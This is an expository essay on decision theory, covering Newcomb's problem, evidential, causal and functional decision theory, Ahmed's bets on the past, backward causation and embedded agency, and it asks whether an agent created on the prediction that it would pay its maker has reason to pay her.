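# Whether an agent's origins can give it reasons for action: embedded choice, non-causal influence on the past, and AI

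## What does it mean to reason about one's own origins?

Suppose a programmer can start one of many possible agents, and she starts only one that she predicts will pay her $1,000 out of its first earnings. The agent she starts now has the money, and nothing it does can undo its having been started. Does it have a reason to pay her?

Cases like this one are creation cases, in which an agent's existence depended on a prediction of its choice, or on selection for choices like it. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, disagree about these cases. Some hold that the agent should keep the money, because it already exists and would gain nothing by paying. Others answer that the programmer never starts agents who reason that way, and that this counts against the reasoning. In one version the maker is Prometheus, who creates only people he expects to choose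 a certain box. The boxes come from an older puzzle, in which the prediction determines a sum of money but not whether the agent exists. People developed most of the theories they now apply to creation cases while trying to solve that puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already examined the agent, and she put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take B alone. The contents can no longer change. The agent knows all of this except what she predicted.

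| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent can then work out what it should expect to receive, given each choice:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Unlike the case for one-boxing, the case for two-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's record. If the agent's probability that B is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. The choice comes too late to change p, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one option is better in every state of the world that the choice doesn't affect.

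The predictor need not be nearly so good for the two arguments to conflict. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lets R stand for her accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor who is right just over 50.05% of the time is enough. The threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so it would be 55% if the large prize were only ten times the small one. Nozick thought that opinion would divide only over a nearly infallible predictor, and presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks Nozick misjudged people, and notes that philosophers now commonly set the predictor's accuracy at 90%. The low threshold matters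 for creation cases because parents and selection processes are at best poor predictors of choices.

These sums hold only if nothing else the agent knows bears on whether the prediction was correct. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore infer that B is empty before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

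### Three rules for choosing

The main theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, the average worth of an act's possible outcomes with each outcome weighted by its probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. Let U be utility (dollars, in these examples), A the agent's act and a any one of the acts open to it, O what the agent observes and o the particular thing it has observed. E[U | …] is the expected value of U given whatever stands to the right of the bar. The agent should pick the a that maximises:

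- evidential decision theory (EDT): E[U | A = a, O = o]
- causal decision theory (CDT): E[U | do(A = a), O = o]
- functional decision theory (FDT): E[U | do(F(o) = a)]

The EDT formula is an ordinary conditional expectation. The agent supposes that it has done a, updates all its beliefs about the world on that supposition, including those about the past, and calculates the expected utility. The first calculation above works this way, so an EDT agent takes one box.

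In the CDT formula, "do" is an operator introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(A = a), the agent sets the act to a as if from outside and recomputes only what lies causally downstream of it. The act and the prediction tend to match because both reflect the agent's predisposition, but neither causes the other. Setting the act therefore leaves p unchanged, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. Causal theorists reached this result before Pearl's notation existed. In David Lewis's version, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the value of an act a is the sum of P(K) × U(K and a) over a set of hypotheses K. Each K specifies in full how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. P(K) is the unconditional probability of the hypothesis, so it does not vary with the act. Newcomb's problem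 needs only two such hypotheses, "B is full" and "B is empty".

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents FDT, the most recent of the three theories, as a rival to the other two. F(o) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it receives observation o. The agent supposes that this output is different and recomputes everything that depends on it, wherever the procedure runs or someone has modelled it accurately. A good predictor's forecast depends on the output in this way. If the output is "one box", B is full with probability 0.99; if it is "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so an FDT agent takes one box.

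Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the forecast and the act "subjunctive dependence". Two events are related in this way when both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not one causes the other. They concede that this idea has a serious problem, because a fixed program has only one output for a given input. Supposing that it gave a different output means supposing something logically impossible, and no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists.

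### Correlation through a common cause

EDT and FDT give the same figures for Newcomb's problem but differ in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking itself does not cause the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent must decide whether to smoke but cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

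On the simplest model, where all and only the people with the lesion smoke, the conditional expectations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because it already either has the lesion or lacks it. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision procedure, and a different output from that procedure would not change the lesion.

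Refraining looks like a mistake to most people, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates this with a version about chewing gum. In this version, carriers of a certain gene tend both to chew gum and to die young of throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die this way, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but learning that a friend has started chewing it is still bad news, because it makes it more likely that the friend carries the gene.

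Nozick challenged one-boxers to say what separates cases like these from Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky has an answer that even a causal theorist can accept. If a CDT agent could bind itself irrevocably to one box before the predictor examines it, it would do so, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill B. The same agent would decline to bind itself never to chew gum, because that would not change its genes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows the difference in a diagram. In the lesion case, arrows run from the lesion to both smoking and cancer, which statisticians call confounding, and the agent's decision theory affects its health only through what the agent then does. In Newcomb's problem, he adds an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. He measures the arrow's strength as Δ, which is how much following CDT instead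 of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Agents made to follow CDT end up richer on average only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual dollars. If Δ is zero, CDT agents do better in Newcomb's problem as well as in the lesion case.

Creation cases challenge the binding test. The agent did not exist when its maker predicted what it would do, so it could not have bound itself beforehand. If it has a reason to do as she predicted, it can find that reason only after she has made the prediction.

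Some evidentialists deny that EDT gives the wrong advice in the lesion case. According to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", once an agent notices its own craving, it already has the evidence about the lesion, and smoking adds none. But the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the lesion example, for a reason that favours EDT: in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them would not exist. The example still shows clearly how evidence can come from a common cause, but it is a poor basis for ranking the theories.

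### Choosing after the result is in view

In a variant called transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor has put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. So does an EDT agent: it can see the million, and its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. Neal reports that advocates of both theories widely regard this as the rational choice. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 on the table. It asks what follows if its procedure, given the sight of a full B, outputs one act or the other, and it does not take for granted that B is full. Assuming that it would take the $1,000 if it ever found B empty, with a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

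- procedure outputs one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- procedure outputs two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The $1,000 in the first line comes from the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and the agent finds B empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats updatelessness, or setting aside what one has seen, as a separate component that can be added to any of the theories. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule specifying what it does in each situation it might face, and then follows that policy in the situation it is in. It chooses the policy π that maximises E[U | do(Π = π)], where Π is the agent's policy, without conditioning on any observation. (The evidential version conditions on the policy, without the "do".) The agent must both choose a policy instead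 of a single act and set aside its observations when choosing, since an agent that chose a policy while still conditioning on the full box would take both boxes as before. An updateless agent therefore acts as it would have bound itself to act, given the opportunity.

FDT combines updateless choice with dependence on a shared computation, and another case shows that the second can matter when the first does not. Two psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. The twins observe nothing before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference. An updateless CDT agent still defects, because a physical change to its own policy would not change its twin's. An FDT agent cooperates, because it treats both choices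 as outputs of one procedure.

| | Newcomb | Smoking lesion | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | refrain | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | smoke | two boxes | defect |
| FDT | one box | smoke | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | refrain | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | smoke | one box | defect |

The transparent column matters most for questions about origins. An agent in a creation case has already observed that it exists, which is like having seen that the box is full. If it conditions on existing, its choice can neither cause its creation nor give it evidence about whether it was created. If it chooses updatelessly, it asks which policy looks best without taking its existence as given. The analogy is imperfect because someone who finds box B empty exists to bear the loss, while it is unclear whether never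 existing is a loss to anyone.

### What "retrocausal" can mean

One-boxing can sound like an attempt to influence the past, and the idea of acting so as to have been created can sound even more like one. The word "retrocausal" lumps together three different claims about how a choice relates to an earlier event.

Retrocausation in the strict sense means that a later event causes an earlier one, so taking only box B today would cause the predictor to have filled it yesterday. If that were so, the puzzle would disappear, because a CDT agent would take one box like everyone else. Yudkowsky similarly points out that no decision theorist would take both boxes if the predictor waited to see the choice before deciding whether to fill box B. Nozick explicitly set aside influence backwards in time, and most later writers have done the same. Neal mentions one exception, Schmidt, who argues that a highly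 accurate predictor is best understood as a case of backward causation, but Neal finds no backward causation in the ordinary sense in Schmidt's scenario.

A much weaker claim is that an act is evidence of an earlier event, which requires only correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next without influencing it. It is equally evidence of heads on an earlier toss. Similarly, smoking is evidence of a lesion that formed years before. Proponents of EDT and CDT agree that such evidence exists but disagree over whether it should count in a decision. Causal theorists say it should not, because a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them.

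Subjunctive dependence falls between these two. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, even if the calculators have different manufacturers, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, since one would still be pink if the other's buyer had chosen green. Two things can be related both subjunctively and causally, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator displays.

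The predictor and the agent are supposed to be like the two calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it is a mistake to imagine the agent's act coming out differently while an accurate forecast of it stays the same. They deny that this involves retrocausal physics, and their ideal agent agrees that no signal travels from its act to the earlier forecast. Their claim is only about which suppositions to use in deliberating, so a physicist could accept or reject it without changing any view about time.

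Dependence on the output of an agent's own procedure is also harder to test than evidential or causal dependence. Observing similar agents' choices can show that an act is evidence of something, and a randomised trial can show what an act causes, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover by observation and experiment what depends on the output of its own procedure. This is not a problem in the standard examples, because the problem description states the dependence. But a real maker may have modelled the agent's reasoning or may only have noticed a trait that correlates with it, and the agent would have to find out which.

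### Agents inside the world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so others can copy it, predict it or select it. Every human being is an embedded agent, but the standard mathematics of choice describes agents that stand outside their world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent, and describes it as a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as acting on its environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Such a model has no place for the question of why the agent exists. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the opposite picture, in which the environment is one large computation that simulates the agent.

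An agent that is part of the world may share it with others like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI's guarantees fail in this case. AIXI is optimal for a very broad class of environments, but that class excludes environments that contain a second AIXI. AIXI therefore cannot represent a world that contains its own double, even in a problem as simple to describe as the twins' dilemma.

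People seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues observe that others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the predictor is a program that reads the agent's policy directly. One box holds $1 and the other holds up to $10. The policy takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This probability equals p when α = 1, and it is one half whatever the policy when α = 0.5. Raising p from 0 to 1 gives up the sure $1 and adds 10 × (2α − 1) dollars in expectation, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once α exceeds 0.55, the same threshold that the earlier formula gives for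 a ten-to-one prize ratio. The paper reports that its agent, whose model of the world allows for a predictor that reads policies, found the better choice.

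## Can a choice bear on a past it does not cause?

Anyone who has a program's code can run it twice, and no predictor could have a better model of an agent than a second copy of it. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* bases its case against CDT on this possibility. An AI system is a deterministic program that always gives the same output for the same inputs. It wants money for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and present both, in simulation, with an identical room, whiteboard and markers. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for light from one to reach the other before both have chosen.

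A CDT agent takes the $1,000, as it would against a psychological twin. Suppose it is 99% sure that its copy will do the same. It then values sending the million at $10,000, for the 1% chance that the copy sends a million back, and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. The $1,000 difference is the same whatever probability it assigns. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure. Unless the computer malfunctions, the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the agent should expect $1,000,000 if it sends the million and $1,000 if it doesn't.

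Carlsmith describes this relation as a kind of control. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. It could not make the two boards differ even if offered ten million dollars to do so. In his view, an agent that thinks "even if my copy cooperates, I would do better to defect" has misunderstood its situation, because the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect.

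The same argument applies to the past. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and the agent chooses on Friday. The program's state on Monday, together with its rules, already determined its output for Friday's inputs, although perhaps nobody had worked it out. Whichever button the agent presses on Friday will be the one that Monday's state was always going to produce. A sceptic could check this by running a backup untouched since Monday. Carlsmith denies that the agent changes anything about Monday, since Monday is not first one way and then another. But nobody can change the future of a deterministic world in that sense either, and people still think they control some of it.

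This reverses a familiar argument against free will. The argument is that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one act, then a person who was free to act otherwise would also be free to choose the past or the laws, which nobody is free to do. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that people can act freely in a deterministic world, and concludes that they do choose the past in the sense that matters for decisions.

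He would extend the conclusion to imperfect copies, such as one with small copying errors or a different coloured hat, as long as the two choices remain strongly correlated. This weakens the argument somewhat. An agent might defect while its imperfect copy cooperates, so a causal theorist can no longer be accused of including an impossible outcome in the calculation.

### What does the controlling

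The agent may not control its copy. In the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent deliberates about the output of its decision procedure, which may be a small part of the agent. Two strangers who face the same simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. The calculation determines what both of them do without either stranger controlling the other. If they are then each asked for a drawing that would make a child laugh, they will produce different drawings, because drawing depends on much more of a person than the calculation did. Likewise, a predictor may foresee which button an agent will press without being able to foresee what the agent would draw.

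On this view, the person does not control the past. The procedure controls what follows each time something runs it or correctly works out its answer. Some of those times may come before the person deliberates, or even before the person exists, but nothing before the earliest of them depends on the procedure. Exact copies are a special case, because everything about the agent occurs in both places and it may be pointless to ask which of the two the agent is.

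This correction considerably narrows the claim for an agent that thinks about its origins. The maker's decision to start the agent depends on the agent's procedure only if she first worked through its reasoning, not if she relied on a trait that merely correlates with such reasoning.

### The reply that this is only news

Causal theorists can accept all these facts about copies and still deny that they amount to control. Gallow defends this reply in *Decision and foreknowledge* with a case in which neither option dominates the other. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always hold the same amount of money. A perfectly accurate predictor put $100 in each if she expected the agent to take Lefty and $10 in each if she expected it to take Righty. An EDT agent takes Lefty, because taking Lefty is evidence that each box holds $100. A CDT agent has no preference, because the amount is already fixed and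 is the same in both boxes.

Gallow admits that the pull towards Lefty is strong, but he calls it an illusion of control. The agent gains reason to expect $100 as it leans towards Lefty and loses that reason as it leans towards Righty. It therefore controls what it should believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money. To dispel the illusion, he asks us to imagine a friend who must choose while we can see inside the boxes. If our friend follows EDT, they would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. We can see that the boxes hold the same amount, so we would think the $90 wasted. David Lewis called reasoning like our friend's "managing the news".

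The onlooker test doesn't settle the case of the software twins. An onlooker who sees the copy about to cooperate can say that the agent would gain an extra $1,000 by defecting, and can also be certain that it won't defect. She and Carlsmith expect the same events, and disagree only about whether a supposition that cannot come true should count when the agent chooses. Gallow's case also involves such a supposition, since a perfect predictor never leaves $100 for someone who takes Righty.

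### Ahmed's bet on the past

*Causal Decision Theory is false*, by Arif Ahmed, presents a version of the problem without a copy or a predictor. Ahmed assumes that an agent is free to take either of two bets, and that at every earlier time a cause already existed that determined which one it would take. Both bets concern a proposition P, that the past state of the world and the laws of nature together determined the agent to take Bet 2. The agent is sure that determinism is true and that it cannot influence the past or the laws.

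| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out what a CDT agent should conclude. Let q be its probability that P is true. It holds q fixed, since it cannot cause P to be true or false:

- Bet 1: 10q − 1 × (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2: 1q − 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whatever q is, so it dominates. But Bet 1 wins only if the past determined the agent to take Bet 2, and in that case the agent takes Bet 2. Everyone who takes Bet 1 therefore loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

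Reconsidering does not help a CDT agent. If it begins 90% sure that it will take Bet 2, it values Bet 1 at $8.90 and Bet 2 at −$0.10. Once it has settled on Bet 1, it knows P is false, and the values become −$1 and −$10. It still prefers Bet 1, though it is now certain to lose, because it believes Bet 2 would have cost it ten times as much. An EDT agent compares a certain loss of $1 from Bet 1 with a certain gain of $1 from Bet 2, so it takes Bet 2.

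Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. He thinks deliberating agents should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. The past differences are usually microscopic and nobody has reason to care about them, but in this case they determine who wins.

A CDT agent can give the same answer here as in Newcomb's problem. In its world P was false, so it could lose either $1 or $10, and it lost $1. Agents who took Bet 2 had better options but didn't choose the best one available to them. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks the comparison with Newcomb's problem is a good one and doubts that Ahmed's case is the counterexample it appears to be.

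Part of his doubt concerns what P means. Somemight read P as the claim that the past, whatever it was like, causes the agent to take Bet 2. The agent can make that claim false by taking Bet 1, so its truth is within the agent's influence, and a CDT agent would take Bet 2 like everyone else. To get the result Ahmed wants, P has to describe the intrinsic state of the world long ago and name the laws instead of referring to "the true laws".

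Schwarz also asks how anyone would settle the bets, since nobody can inspect the state of the world 10,000 years ago. Ahmed suggests that the bookmaker could infer whether P was true from which bet the agent took. But then the payment depends on the act rather than on the distant past, so it is an ordinary effect of the act.

Schwarz therefore removes the bookmaker. The agent must raise or lower its hand. It enjoys raising its hand, but it has a stronger wish that the world 10,000 years ago was in a state that, under certain specified laws, leads to its lowering its hand. Lowering its hand would be excellent evidence that this wish had come true, but Schwarz is inclined to think that the agent should raise its hand, because the pleasure of doing so is the only thing it can bring about. His version is the fairer test of CDT, because much of the appeal of Bet 2 comes from the certain loss of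 a dollar on Bet 1, and that loss is hard to describe without a bookmaker who pays out according to what the agent did.

### What would have been different

Schwarz thinks a companion case of Ahmed's is more serious. An agent has strong evidence for L, a complete deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and wants only to affirm truths and deny falsehoods. It can affirm L by raising its hand or deny L by lowering it. It seems obvious that the agent should affirm the theory it believes.

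If the agent holds the distant past fixed, however, it can reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the past, under L, leads it to lower its hand. If it raised its hand, L would be false, so it would be affirming a falsehood. If it lowered its hand, it would probably be denying a truth, but it would have a small chance of being right. Now suppose the past, under L, leads it to raise its hand. If it lowered its hand, L would be false, so its denial would certainly be correct. If it raised its hand, its affirmation would only probably be correct. It does better by denying L in both cases.

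Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the difficulty to the facts outside an agent's causal control, which include the distant past and the laws of nature. CDT seems to require the agent to hold both fixed while it imagines acting in different ways. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent does, so it has to let one of them vary to imagine doing anything else.

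The usual approach, which Kment traces to Lewis, is to let the laws vary. Had the agent acted otherwise, history would have been the same until shortly before the act, and then a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, lets the past vary instead. On Dorr's account, if you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, the laws would still have been true and history would have been different all the way back, though only very slightly until shortly before the blink. People can therefore still rely on most of what they know about history when they ask what would have happened.

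If the agent adopts Dorr's account and chooses by asking what would happen if it took each option, the two cases are no longer a problem. Had it taken Bet 2, the past would have been one that led to Bet 2, and it would have won a dollar. The agent also affirms the theory it believes, because the truth of L doesn't vary with its choice. Ahmed replies that a theory that lets the past depend non-causally on the act no longer deserves to be called causal. Schwarz partly agrees. If the agent lowers its hand, then on Dorr's account the happy state of the ancient world would have obtained, but not because the agent lowered its hand, and nobody could give the agent credit for it.

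Kment then offers a bet that defeats Dorr's account using the account's own assumptions. The payoffs stay the same, but the proposition is now that the laws lead from yesterday's actual state of the world to the agent's taking Bet 2. "Yesterday's actual state" refers to the same particular state even when the agent imagines a different history. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same whatever the agent chose, so the proposition's truth would not have depended on the choice either. Bet 1 again looks $9 better, but everyone who takes it still loses.

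Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Schwarz explains this proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* but is not convinced by it. Elga writes in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that causal decision theorists want to affirm a deterministic theory they believe and also to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but that many existing decision theories do not allow both. Fusco (2023) answers Elga with a defence of causal decision theory that treats laws of nature as predictors.

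### Weighing two theories by a belief in determinism

Kment's own solution is that an agent should never suppose that a fact is false if the agent is certain that its decision does not affect that fact. In Ahmed's original case, the agent knows that the laws make P true if it takes Bet 2 and false if it takes Bet 1. Because this is a fact about the laws, the agent must hold it fixed when considering either bet. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 $1. Kment adds that the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with the unaffected facts.

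From these two ideas he derives a formula that combines EDT and CDT. Let D be the proposition that the facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether it does A. Then

U(A) = w × EV(A | D) + (1 − w) × CV(A | not D),

where EV is the value that an EDT agent would give the act, CV is the value that a CDT agent would give it, and w is the agent's probability for D on the assumption that the unaffected facts are compatible with A. An agent that is certain that such facts determine its act chooses by EDT and takes Bet 2. If it is certain that they do not, it chooses by CDT and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

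For agents in between, the size of the prizes matters a great deal. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time whether or not D is true, and that w is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if D is true, and $1,000 less if D is false. It therefore comes out ahead when

w × 979,000 > (1 − w) × 1,000,

that is, when w is greater than about 0.1%. Kment presents his theory as agreeing with CDT about some Newcomb cases and not others, but with the usual dollars it agrees only for agents who are almost certain that nothing beyond their influence determines their choice. A deterministic program that knows what it is, and knows that it has no influence over its inputs, would have a w close to 1. It would cooperate with its copy.

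### News from the future

In the cases so far, an act is evidence about the past. An agent might also have foreknowledge, which Gallow defines as knowledge caused by the future events it is about. It could come from an oracle who sees the future or a time traveller who remembers it. Some philosophers have thought that foreknowledge poses a new difficulty for CDT, but Gallow argues that it does not.

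In one of Gallow's cases, a child and the child's sister each have a present, and the child knows that one holds a toy and the other holds coal. An oracle announces that the child will put a decorative sticker on the present that holds the toy. An EDT agent in the child's place would put the sticker on its own present. Gallow sees no reason to do so, because the sticker doesn't alter what is in either box. As with Lefty and Righty, he says the child controls what to believe about the present but not what is in it.

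Foreknowledge does matter to a CDT agent when it concerns something the act does not affect. Suppose a bet on a fair coin gains $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. It is worth $25 on average, but an oracle has already foreseen tails. An agent that reasoned only from the objective chances would take the bet and lose $50. Gallow's agent declines the bet because he holds fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice, including how the coin will land.

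A harder case goes back to a letter that Lewis wrote in 1982, in which someone can spend all their money on armour before a battle and already knows that they will survive. In Gallow's version the chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. He assigns a value of 10 to surviving and 1 to keeping the money. Let b be the agent's probability that it will buy the armour. Since it knows it will survive, it calculates:

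- buying: 10 × b + 9 × (1 − b) = 9 + b
- not buying: 2 × b + 11 × (1 − b) = 11 − 9b

The 9 is the value of buying for an agent that in fact does not buy, since the armour would give it a 90% chance of living. The 2 is the value of not buying for an agent that in fact buys, since without the armour it would have only a 10% chance of living. Buying has the higher value if b is above 20%, and not buying does otherwise. So whichever choice the agent confidently expects to make looks correct. Gallow regards this as a fault in CDT, but an old one that also appears in cases without foreknowledge.

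Lewis did not know what to advise. According to *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024), he thought there were excellent reasons both for and against buying the armour, and wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct applied to such a case.

Huw Price uses foreknowledge to attack CDT. In a case that Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, a fair coin tossed at midnight determines whether an opaque box will hold a million pounds (tails) or nothing (heads). A second box holds a thousand pounds. A reliable source who has seen the future reports that the coin lands tails in 99% of cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99% of cases where they take both. Price thinks it would be foolish to ignore this report. He proposes that causal dependence is the dependence that an expert evidential reasoner would rely on when deciding,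 so taking only the opaque box does raise the chance of tails. A causal theorist can reject this redefinition and maintain that the toss is still independent of the choice, and that anyone who takes only the opaque box gives up a thousand pounds.

### Acts that cause earlier events

None of these arguments requires an act to cause anything in the past. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett asked whether it could make sense to try to cause a past event. He imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days, and spend two days returning. The chief dances for all six days so that they will be brave, which means that for the last two he is trying to influence a hunt that is already over.

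Dummett thought that the obvious objection to the chief fails because it would also rule out any precaution about the future. The objection is that the young men either were brave or were not, so his dancing is either unnecessary or useless. One could argue in the same way that a person either will or will not die in an air raid, so any precaution is either unnecessary or useless. He then considered a more demanding test, in which observers return early and report that the men were cowards, and someone challenges the chief to dance anyway. If he dances and the report is true, the dance did not work. If something always prevents him from dancing in such cases, then dancing is not fully in his power.

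Dummett concluded that the chief can't consistently hold three beliefs: that his dancing is correlated with the men's bravery, that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can find out whether they were brave independently of what he intends to do. An agent can sensibly try to bring about a past event only if it gives up the last of these. People normally believe they can find out about the past independently of what they intend to do, which helps explain why trying to bring about a past event seems absurd and trying to bring about a future one does not.

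If backward causation existed, a CDT agent would treat effects on the past like any other effects. On Kment's account of the theory, the agent holds the past fixed except where its act causally influences it. If Newcomb's predictor used an accurate record, sent back from the future, of how many boxes the chooser takes, a CDT agent would have a causal reason to take only one. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that a causal theorist might still try to take both boxes. If the million is there, some accident must stop the chooser from getting the extra thousand, but the chooser will at least have tried to get it.

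Nikk Effingham argues that time travel gives causal theorists reason to act like evidential theorists even when there is no ordinary causal process between the act and the outcome. In one of his examples, you are on an archaeological dig where everyone keeps what they find, and you would give up a thumb for a certain statue. You read in tomorrow's newspaper, which someone has brought back from the future, that a person with one thumb will find it. Everyone on the dig appears to have both thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should use them to cut off one of your thumbs.

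To support this, Effingham considers a time traveller who plans to kill his own grandfather before his parents' births. The traveller is a good shot, but anyone who bets on him will lose, because his grandfather certainly survived. When betting, we should therefore say "if he tried, he would fail", even if only a remarkable accident would stop him. Effingham generalizes that an impossible course of events is always more remote than an improbable one. In another example, someone can trick an enemy into attempting a journey in time that is almost always impossible. If the enemy tried, something would have to prevent the journey, and only an unlikely virus could. Effingham concludes that the virus depends on the trick, and that this dependence either is causation or should count the same way in a decision.

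Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this argument concerns impossibility, not time travel. If the finder has one thumb, it is impossible for you to find the statue while you still have both of yours. But it does not follow that you would find it if you cut one off, because someone else with one thumb might find it instead. Effingham could rule this out by stipulating that everyone else has two thumbs. The newspaper would then already imply that you will find the statue, and you could look forward to that while regretting that you will somehow lose a thumb first. Cutting it off would help cause the newspaper report, but nobody has shown that it would help cause the discovery.

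The programmer starts only agents that will pay her $1,000. If she had watched the payment in advance through a crystal ball, the agent's existence would be one of the effects of paying, so a CDT agent would have a reason to pay. But the agent already knows that it exists, much as Dummett's chief knows how the hunt went once the observers have reported. If the agent also believes that it is free to refuse, it has to doubt that the crystal ball is always right.

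## How can an agent reason about a choice when it is part of the world it models?

To decide whether to pay its maker, an agent has to compare what would happen if it paid with what would happen if it refused. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code and inputs determine which it will do. An agent that can read its own code might therefore discover that one of the futures it is comparing is impossible.

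An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so it cannot try out its possible acts like numbers in a formula, as an agent outside that world could. As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), its model has to fit inside the world, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical object.

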